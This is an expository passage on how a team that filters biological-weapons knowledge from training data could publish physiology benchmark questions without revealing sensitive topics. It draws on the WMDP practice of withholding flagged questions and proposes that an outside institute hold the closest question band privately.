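Questions about physiology are safe to publish, but publishing is riskier for a team that filters out knowledge about biological weapons. The harmless questions closest to what it filters may border on dangerous material, and a long list of them could show an attacker which subjects the team considers sensitive.

Li, Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with WMDP. They asked experts to flag sensitive questions and had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question. They removed 122 biosecurity questions and kept them private. Two models were similarly accurate on the private and public questions, before and after unlearning. A test of harmless questions on related topics can therefore indicate how much a model knows about more dangerous material, so the team may be able to measure the drop in accuracy on the filtered topic without writing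 hazardous questions.

The closest harmless band could stay private as well. An outside institute could hold the questions, run the models and publish only the score and its error bars. The public could not check individual questions, so the institute should have independent experts confirm that the questions are harmless and the answer key is correct. The more distant bands can be public, so anyone could repeat that part of the test.
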